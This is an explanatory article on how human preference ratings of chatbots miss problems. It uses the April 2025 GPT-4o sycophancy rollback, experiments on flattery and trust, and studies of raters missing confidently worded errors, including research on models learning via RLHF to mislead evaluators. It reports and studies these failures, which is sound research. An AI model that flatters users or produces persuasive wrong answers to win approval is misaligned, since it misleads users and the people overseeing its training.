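A developer with enough votes can learn precisely which of two models people prefer, but the votes don't show whether that model behaves as intended. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. People who tried the new version before its release liked it, while some of OpenAI's testers felt something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

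### What OpenAI changed and how it checked

OpenAI explained the episode on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

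Giving more weight to predicted thumbs-up ratings can make a flattering answer beat an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes answers like it more common. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

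OpenAI reviewed each model in four ways before release. It tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. It ran safety tests, mostly for harm a malicious user might cause. Internal experts talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

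The fixed tests and the A/B test generally looked good. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

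OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

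### Why more users would not have helped

The A/B test may well have measured accurately how much users liked the new version. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the update was good overall, when its own published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy. If flattery raises approval, then

measured win rate = win rate on intended behaviour + effect of flattery + sampling error

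A larger sample shrinks only the last term. Suppose people who judged by the Model Spec would choose the new version 47 per cent of the time, but flattery adds 6 points among ordinary users. Their true win rate is then 53 per cent, and a larger test is more likely to favour the wrong version:

| Votes | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a significant win for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 7% |
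| 1,000 | 50–56% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% | over 99% |

If OpenAI had collected 100 votes, the result would probably have been inconclusive, and the company might have listened to its testers. With 10,000 votes, it would have had a narrow confidence interval for the update's win rate entirely above 50 per cent, wrongly favouring the update.

A more specific weakness of the A/B test was that OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks both to help train the model and to help judge it. Any habit that earned clicks during training, good or bad, was likely to earn them again in the test.

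The users who rated the answers had also written the prompts. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Unlike a hired rater, someone who asks whether their own business plan is brilliant has a stake in the answer.

Not all users approved, however. Lambert describes a huge backlash after the full release. The number of thumbs-up ratings can rise even if a minority of users strongly dislike the change. Unlike a written complaint, it doesn't show what they dislike.

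### How people rate sycophantic answers

Later experiments have confirmed that people often rate sycophantic answers highly, but the result depends on what the answers are compared with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions it endorsed rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.27 to 0.66). They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

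The interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. In Thurstone's model, a person from the endorsed group would give the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery.

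Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral version. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

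A longer trial might not have changed OpenAI's result. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among three chatbots and a group with none. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot kept finding it more helpful than the other users found theirs. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which ratings of the chatbot's answers would not have shown.

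People don't seem to want ever more flattery, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investing and sharing money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. People rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but if users always rewarded more flattery, we would expect its ratings to be higher.

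*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern when 200 people each discussed political topics with one of four versions of a chatbot. Satisfaction was 0.64 points lower on a five-point scale for the version told to put accuracy before agreement than for the ordinary version. But the two extra-sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The instructions changed both the chatbot's warmth and its willingness to disagree, so it is unclear which one people were reacting to.

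These results complicate the usual explanation of the GPT-4o episode, that users approved of the update because it flattered them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated GPT-5.2, a newer model, 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o. An update that improved a model that much and added as much flattery as the study's instructions did would still raise its overall rating by about 0.11 points, even though users slightly disliked the flattery. OpenAI's update combined several changes, so its A/B test could not show whether flattery had helped the new version or other improvements had outweighed it.

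The form of the flattery also affects whether users trust a chatbot. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a chatbot that shifted toward the user's opinion gained trust if its tone was neutral but lost trust if it also paid compliments, which made the sycophancy more visible. An earlier experiment with 100 people, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), found that trust fell when a chatbot gave false answers to agree with users.

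### Whether people recognise the flattery

People can like sycophancy without recognising it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and they considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Asking users whether a model is biased could therefore make a sycophantic update look even better.

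In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two chatbots to help fix faulty machine-learning programs. One was sycophantic and endorsed the students' mistaken ideas, while the other corrected them. The students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot but rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a difference, twelve students said they had not, seven described one related to sycophancy, and five noticed a difference but attributed it to formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations.

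Those five resemble OpenAI's testers, who sensed a change and described it as one of tone and style. Some students also thought the chatbot had offered few alternatives because they had asked poor questions. With only 24 students, the true share who recognised sycophancy could be anywhere from 15 to 49 per cent, and the similar ratings don't show that the chatbots seemed equally good. Each student also spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot.

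People recognise sycophancy much better when the question names what to look for. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rate the chatbot on eight items, such as whether it "showed excessive flattery" or questioned the user's assumptions. The items cover uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement. The average scores of a sycophantic and a challenging chatbot were 2.32 standard deviations apart in a study with 291 readers and 1.57 apart in a second study with 295. With gaps this large, a random reader's score for the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than another random reader's score for the challenging one about 95 per cent of the time in the first study and about 87 per cent in the second.

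Ratings of separate attributes also show why an overall rating can miss the problem. Readers trusted a chatbot less if they thought it was eager to please (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies) and more if it seemed excited about the conversation (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. An update that increases all three could leave each reader's overall trust much the same, because the first two effects would cancel.

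### The case against relying on the testers

The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting A/B tests and automated evaluations overrule its testers. That is easy to say in hindsight. The testers' doubts became public because the update failed, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Lambert points out that new models often seem a little strange, and that testers can find it very hard to work out what is wrong or whether they are imagining it.

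There were also few testers, and they presumably knew they were trying a new version. Someone looking for faults in a new model may mistake ordinary variation between answers for faults, just as people report preferences between identical potato chips.

Suppose ten testers try each update, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a good one. At least one tester will object to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, of good updates, so a company that acted on every objection would block most of them. If it required at least three objections, it would block only 7 per cent of good updates. It would still catch 83 per cent of bad ones if each tester had a 40 per cent chance of noticing the fault.

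So "some testers felt that it was off" could be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many felt that way and how often testers feel that way about good updates. The calculation also assumes that testers judge independently. If one tester's remark in a meeting persuades two others, their three objections provide little more evidence than one.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions. About 82 per cent expected it to push people with opposite inclinations further apart, but it brought them closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Predicting an experiment's result differs from trying out a model, but the finding is a reason to check experts' impressions instead of deferring to them.

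### What a trained panel would add

If consumers and expert tasters disagreed about a product, a food company could have a trained panel score its attributes and ordinary consumers rate how much they liked it. OpenAI's testers had much of the expertise such a panel needs, since they were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention a shared list of attributes, a common scale or any attempt to hide which version was which.

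A panel would start with a tester's vague complaint that the model felt off. The tester would find answers that gave this impression, and the panel would agree on words for what was wrong with them, perhaps "praises ordinary ideas" or "accepts doubtful claims". Its members would practise on examples until they scored them similarly. They would then separately score new answers from both versions, without knowing which version wrote which. Comparisons of the old version with itself would show how large a difference the panel reports when nothing has changed.

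If the testers' complaint had no basis, the new version's scores would have differed from the old version's by no more than the old version's scores varied between repeated ratings. If the complaint was justified, OpenAI could have seen that users liked the update and that flattery had risen by, say, one point on a five-point scale. The panel would not have had to decide whether more flattery was acceptable, because the Model Spec already discouraged it.

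Rehani and colleagues' scale could supply some of the vocabulary. They began with 30 statements in nine categories and kept the eight that worked best. But the chatbots in their main studies had instructions either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. Two versions of GPT-4o would probably be much harder to tell apart. Their readers were also untrained, so the studies don't show how much training would help.

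Once a panel has named an attribute, software may be able to track it. Three AI models rated 838 conversations on the same eight statements, and their ratings separated the sycophantic chatbot from the challenging one even more sharply than people's ratings had. Neither software nor a panel can score an attribute that nobody has named, so developers would still need testers who talk to a model freely and report anything odd.

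As of December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have reported using a trained, blinded panel of this kind. OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, which gives its testers more influence, but it did not say how many testers would have to object.

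## Accuracy and safety: differences that raters often miss

GPT-4o's flattery was visible to users, even if many didn't recognise it. False statements and risky advice can be harder to spot, because they may be just as well written as accurate statements and safe advice. In a large study that asked people to compare chatbots on safety as well as overall, most safety comparisons ended in a tie.

### Why most safety comparisons were ties

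*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study from Prolific, which recruits research participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. The researchers recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the ranking to match census data.

Each participant chose a topic and sent messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, and a median of six, they picked the better model or a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, "trust, ethics and safety", and the overall winner.

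Participants called a tie in 10 per cent of comparisons on the overall winner and in 65 per cent on trust, ethics and safety. At those rates, 1,000 comparisons yield 900 decisive judgments overall and 350 on safety. With those numbers, the smallest win rate the study could reliably detect would be 55 per cent overall and 59 per cent on safety.

Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been about equally safe. But their definition of this dimension included reliability, and 28 models of varying ability are unlikely to have been equally reliable. Some participants evidently saw a difference, since Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for smooth conversation but only twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

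Another possible explanation is that the conversations gave the models few chances to be unsafe. About 72 per cent were requests for information, and popular topics included sport (9 per cent) and cooking (8 per cent). A model that gives reckless medical advice may still answer questions about football safely. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend tests on sensitive topics and high-stakes advice. A later analysis of HUMAINE gives it some support. Cases where a person's verdict on trust contradicted their overall choice were concentrated in topics such as health, law and religion, so people seem to notice differences in trustworthiness when the topic raises them.

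Participants may also have been unable to judge. Someone who asks a chatbot for information often doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell which of two confident replies is wrong. Tie rates on the other dimensions fit this explanation, since they were lowest for communication style, at 17 to 20 per cent depending on age, and higher for task performance, at 32 to 39 per cent, which takes more checking.

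HUMAINE can't separate these explanations, because the "tie" button covered both "equally good" and "I can't tell", and nobody had established which answers were unsafe or false. Many of the ties on ethics and safety probably occurred because the conversations didn't raise those issues. Everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe, rarely test a chatbot's ethics. This is a weaker explanation for ties on reliability, which matters in almost any request for information.

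### Age and the limits of prediction

Model rankings depended more on raters' age than on their ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each group supplied only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons for 28 models, but this limitation applies to age, ethnicity and politics.

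Older people also called more ties on the overall winner, 12.5 per cent against 9.7 per cent for the youngest group. Tie rates alone can't show whether they perceived smaller differences or wanted to see a larger difference before naming a winner.

Age still barely predicts how any one person will vote. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and votes up to June 2026, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of how people judge. The two findings are compatible because many models are nearly tied, so a slight tilt in each person's preferences, averaged over thousands of people, is enough to move a model several places.

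Prolific also tried to predict which answer a person would choose, using features of the conversation such as length, structure, hedging and quality as scored by an AI model. The predictions were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An AI judge that read both answers, and in one version the rater's own past reasoning, changed this accuracy by only about one percentage point. In another attempt, an AI model studied people's choices and proposed reasons for them, such as "names its sources". When Prolific scored new conversations for those reasons without revealing which answer the person had chosen, predictions became slightly worse.

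The remaining third of choices may reflect real preferences that the predictors can't detect, or people's own inconsistency. Prolific has not yet asked people to judge the same pair twice. In the study of chatbots with personal memories described earlier, ten people judged pairs twice and chose the same side 68 per cent of the time. At that rate, a predictor that always picked a person's more likely choice would be right 80 per cent of the time if people waver a little on every pair, but as little as 68 per cent if they waver a lot on some. The predictors' 66 per cent may therefore be close to the limit.

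The misses were mostly on pairs of answers with similar scores on everything Prolific measured, so a small gain in accuracy may have little influence on which answer people pick.

### Imitating ChatGPT's style

Two experiments from 2023 looked directly at whether raters notice errors. Several groups had already trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitations with up to 13 billion parameters. They had 71 crowdworkers compare the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and used the majority of three ratings for each prompt.

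The crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter imitation model scored 15 and ChatGPT scored 31. The same model scored 20 before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the training made it less accurate.

The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13 per cent of the time before imitation training and 81 per cent after it. GPT-4 judged the imitation model's tone authoritative in 98 per cent of answers, up from 57 per cent before the training. For example, when asked about two machine-learning algorithms, the imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but got the differences completely wrong.

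"Equal or better" is a generous measure, though, because it counts ties in the imitation's favour. Suppose raters judged 70 per cent of the imitation's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and 30 per cent worse. If the 70 per cent were made up of 30 per cent better and 40 per cent equal, the two models would be level. If it were 5 per cent better and 65 per cent equal, ChatGPT would have won 86 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

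The crowdworkers also never saw the Natural Questions test. They judged answers to everyday prompts, which excluded coding questions because Gudibande and colleagues thought crowdworkers couldn't review code reliably. If the imitation model made fewer mistakes on these prompts, some of its high ratings may have been deserved. The experiment shows that a model can get high ratings despite a large gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show how many errors the raters read and missed.

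### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured missed errors more directly. They had five models answer the same kinds of prompt with different hidden instructions, including one to sound authoritative and one to sound cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused:

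| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Most that crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers', which assumes that every answer the crowdworkers marked as wrong really was wrong. Even on that assumption, the crowdworkers caught at most about a tenth of the confidently worded faulty answers.

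The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their own figures are imprecise. The authoritative answers may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones, since the difference between 24.6 and 12.5 per cent could easily be chance. But the gap between the two groups of checkers on ordinary and authoritative answers is too large to be chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the missed differences well either. As a positive control, the earlier part of the study included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97 per cent of the time. The instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. However, an irrelevant answer is easier to notice than a false date, which raters have to decide to check.

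As in the TextSeal study, majority voting may have hidden some of what individual raters noticed. Hosking and colleagues combined four people's votes on each answer, counting an even split as half. If each person had a 25 per cent chance of spotting an error, the combined detection rate would be only 16 per cent.

Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the quality ratings.

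Prolific's data suggest that people still slightly favour overconfidence in newer models. A well-calibrated answer expresses as much certainty as the evidence supports. Between models of equal strength, an answer one standard deviation better calibrated than its rival would win only about 48 per cent of the time. Detecting a preference that small takes about 4,700 decisive judgments, and Prolific had 49,383. According to Prolific, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, score highly for completeness and trustworthiness but rank in the bottom half for preference.

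An AI model assigned these quality scores, so the results depend on its judgement of what is well calibrated. People respond much more to how well an answer achieves the user's goal than to its calibration. An answer one standard deviation better at achieving that goal would win about 56 per cent of the time.

### Missing errors and approving more of everything

A rater who marks fewer errors may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or may just have become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose a rater checks some answers that are wrong and some that are right. Marking a wrong answer as wrong is a hit, and marking a right one as wrong is a false alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

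d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. D-prime measures sensitivity, as it does in a taste test. The criterion measures how much evidence the rater needs before marking an error. A positive criterion means the rater is reluctant to mark errors, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls a conservative bias.

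| Rater | Hits | False alarms | D-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| More lenient | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Less sensitive | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| More sensitive | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

The lenient and the less sensitive rater both catch half of the wrong answers. They differ only in how often they reject right answers, so a study must include answers known to be right as well as answers known to be wrong to tell them apart. Stricter instructions may be enough to correct a lenient rater, but they would make a less sensitive rater reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

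The totals in Hosking and colleagues' experiment don't show whether confident wording made errors harder to recognise or only made the crowdworkers more trusting. If their d-prime was 1 throughout, a rise in their criterion from about 1.6 to 2.0 would produce the fall from 4.3 to 2.2 per cent without any change in their ability to recognise errors.

A rater's general leniency matters less when they choose between two answers, because it applies to both. But leniency toward confident wording helps only the more confident answer. If one training method makes a model sound more confident, the model's win rate can rise even if its answers are no better.

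Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people seemed less able to spot a model's wrong answers after RLHF. On questions about long texts, they approved 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2 per cent after RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. On programming problems, the rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

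Leniency alone could explain those increases, but on the questions about texts, people's overall error rate also rose, from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent. About half the model's answers were correct both before and after training, so leniency alone would hardly change the overall rate, because raters would make more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on right ones. The rise therefore suggests that people got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

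It is much less clear whether ordinary RLHF causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the texts, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

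Chandna and colleagues re-ran only that one setting and did not repeat the experiment with people. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved but did not fall, so the faults may not be the whole explanation. The original ratings are still evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool people, but they are weak evidence that normal training produces such answers.

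### Experts and more time

Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters as a remedy but didn't measure how much they would help. The closest evidence here comes from Hosking and colleagues, who found factual errors in 20.3 per cent of ordinary answers, while crowdworkers found them in 4.3 per cent. The researchers were careful checkers more than experts on the topics, so the gap may be due more to effort than to knowledge. They also knew what the study was testing.

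More time should help when a task can't be done in the time allowed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a text of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. To read all of it, they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times a normal reading speed. On the programming problems, people had up to ten minutes and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds on average against 540, and tested them slightly more, but still made more mistakes in judging them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and a difference of 18 seconds is little evidence of what an extra hour would do.

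### Sources, AI verdicts and practice

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of what helps raters judge accuracy. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, using the web if they wished. People were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for an AI model that searched the web.

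Taking the majority verdict of five or six people raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority verdict of five people would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The smaller gain suggests that many of them misjudged the same sentences.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences the AI model was least confident about. People got 69.3 per cent of these right without help, and the AI model got about 60 per cent. Only one kind of help made a significant difference. When people saw the AI model's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, they got 73.3 per cent right. Search results without the selected quotations didn't help, nor did a "debate" that showed two opposing AI arguments.

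Showing people the AI model's reasoning and verdict helped in some cases and hurt in others, and the effects cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 71 per cent to about 85 when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help, despite several warnings that the AI model could be mistaken.

The gain from quotations is modest and uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, but the study tested nine kinds of help, and there was about a one in five chance that at least one would do that well even if none worked. A follow-up also found high accuracy with quotations, but it had no concurrent unaided group, and some participants had practised in earlier rounds.

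Practice may have helped more. In a later round, unaided people drawn from the same pool judged 82.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1. If half the sentences were accurate and people were neither lenient nor strict, that would be a rise in d-prime from 1.4 to 1.9. The researchers didn't assign people to practise, so some of the gain may come from weaker raters leaving. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

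Dividing the work between the AI model and people also raised overall accuracy, from 87.7 per cent for the model alone to 89.3 per cent. The model's verdict was used for the sentences it was confident about, and the majority human verdict for the other 280. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when people had quotations, but it was 90.3 per cent with practised people who had no help, so perhaps half of that further gain came from practice.

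Jain and colleagues' AI model did well partly because it could look things up. An AI judge that only reads the answers may be no better than people at noticing errors. In the imitation study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers'. Choi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare summaries from their model, which was trained without human feedback, with summaries from a model trained on human preferences. Automatic tests scored their model's summaries as more faithful to the source, but those summaries won only 47 or 50 per cent of GPT-3.5's comparisons, depending on the decoding method.

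### Narrower questions and more revealing prompts

Asking people about one attribute directs their attention to it. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had rated only quality. The sycophancy scale and the single-answer harm ratings discussed earlier also revealed more than preference ratings did.

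Even when people are asked a specific question, their answers reflect their general impression. In the positive control, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, although such answers can be entirely true. Prolific found that a single factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation across HUMAINE's five ratings, which means that people who like a model overall tend to favour it on everything else.

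Raters also need a question narrow enough to answer. "Trust, ethics and safety" covers everything from honesty about sources to dangerous instructions, so a rater may not know what to look for. "Does the answer give a safe maximum dose?" is much easier to answer, provided the rater has a reliable source for the right dose.

Even when asked a good question, raters can't tell two models apart on prompts where the models behave the same way. Choosing prompts where they behave differently reduces the number of judgments needed, as in the Chatbot Arena examples, and the reduction can be especially large for safety, where such prompts may be rare. Suppose two models differ only when people ask about medicines, which happens in 5 per cent of conversations, and raters choose the safer answer in 80 per cent of those. If raters must guess in all the other conversations, the safer model's win rate is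 only 51.5 per cent, which takes about 11,700 judgments to detect. It takes about 600 if raters can call a tie instead of guessing, and about 30 if every prompt is about medicines.

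## Designing a comparison that can find a difference

Whether raters find a difference depends partly on the question, the prompts and the number of judgments, all of which researchers choose in advance. Suppose a team wants its model to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The team must decide whether to switch from its old training method to a new one.

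### Choosing the question

The team could ask whether people notice a difference between the models, which answers they prefer, or which answers are better in a specific respect. A triangle or degree-of-difference test would show whether people notice a difference, but software can already count how often each model refuses. The team doesn't know whether people prefer the new model's answers.

For harmless requests, raters will see one answer from each model and choose the one they would rather receive, or call a tie. Preference is a poor guide for harmful requests, because someone planning a fraud will prefer the model that helps. For these, trained raters will read one answer at a time and judge whether it would really help someone cause harm.

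The team should report results for harmless and harmful requests separately, because a single win rate covering both could hide a trade-off between them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that training a model for longer could make it refuse fewer harmless requests but comply with more harmful ones.

Pairwise comparison can be slow. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people rate eight texts from four models, with five people using each of four methods. Comparing every pair took 61 minutes on average, while scoring each text separately took 26. But eight texts make 28 pairs, and this team needs only one comparison per prompt.

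### Setting the smallest difference that matters

The team decides that a win rate below 54 per cent would not justify switching models. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, a 54 per cent win rate means that the new model wins about 43 of every 100 comparisons and loses about 37. This would happen if, in about six of every 100 comparisons, the new model answered a harmless request that the old one refused, raters always preferred the answer, and all other votes were ties or split evenly. Expressing the difference as refusals makes it easier to judge whether 54 per cent is a sensible threshold.

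Suppose the old model gives real help with 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the team won't accept a rise of 3 percentage points or more. A one-sided equivalence test can rule out such a rise. If the models are equally safe, the test needs about 900 independently rated answers from each for 90 per cent power. The new model passes if its observed rate is no more than about 1.3 points above the old model's.

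### Calculating the sample

For a 54 per cent win rate, the usual rule gives 2.63 ÷ 0.04², or about 1,640 independent decisive judgments. If each rater supplies 33, and the correlation among one person's judgments is 0.02, then

design effect = 1 + (33 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.64

so the team needs about 2,700. An equivalence test with a 4-point margin needs about 1,690 independent judgments, or 2,770 after the same correction. With 84 raters, the team would have 2,772, enough for both tests. If a fifth of votes are ties, each rater must judge about 41 pairs to supply 33 decisive votes.

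The team could instead use more raters for less time each, or fewer for longer:

| Decisive judgments per rater | Design effect | Decisive judgments needed | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,940 | 194 |
| 33 | 1.64 | 2,690 | 82 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 4,890 | 49 |

With 32 raters or fewer, no number of judgments would be enough. The correlation is also a guess until the team has data from similar raters. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the preference test would need about 4,270 judgments, 33 from each rater.

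Researchers often plan sample sizes without correcting for dependence between observations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that distinguishing a rate of 50 per cent from one of 57 per cent would take 796 observations per condition if they were independent. The researchers acknowledged that their observations were not independent and treated the figure as a rough guide. They collected at least 1,000 per condition, enough to allow for a design effect of about 1.26.

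A team that can't afford enough judgments can look for prompts that reveal larger differences. Otherwise, Lee advises reporting the comparison as underpowered.

### Testing the plan by simulation

The formulas leave out complications such as raters who do unequal amounts of work or call ties at different rates. Simulation can include them. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a procedure that the team could follow:

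1. Choose the statistical test for the final analysis.
2. Write a program that invents votes, with a true win rate of 54 per cent and realistic variation among raters and prompts.
3. Generate thousands of invented datasets and run the test on each.
4. Count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. That share is the power.

They also recommend repeating this for a range of possible differences. With the planned sample, and with the correlation of 0.02 as the only complication, power would be about 38 per cent at a true win rate of 52 per cent, 69 per cent at 53 per cent, 91 per cent at 54 per cent and 98 per cent at 55 per cent.

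Card and colleagues simulated studies that used rating scales and found that the most common design in their survey, three raters and 100 items, usually had too little statistical power. With the variation typical of their datasets, it could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale. A simulation in which all raters behave alike would have overstated the design's power.

*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to plan a listening test of 24 systems that turn recordings into sheet music. When each listener made 30 comparisons, the simulated studies recovered a stable ranking 76 per cent of the time with 40 listeners, 87 per cent with 60 and 92 per cent with 80. The final study had 106 listeners.

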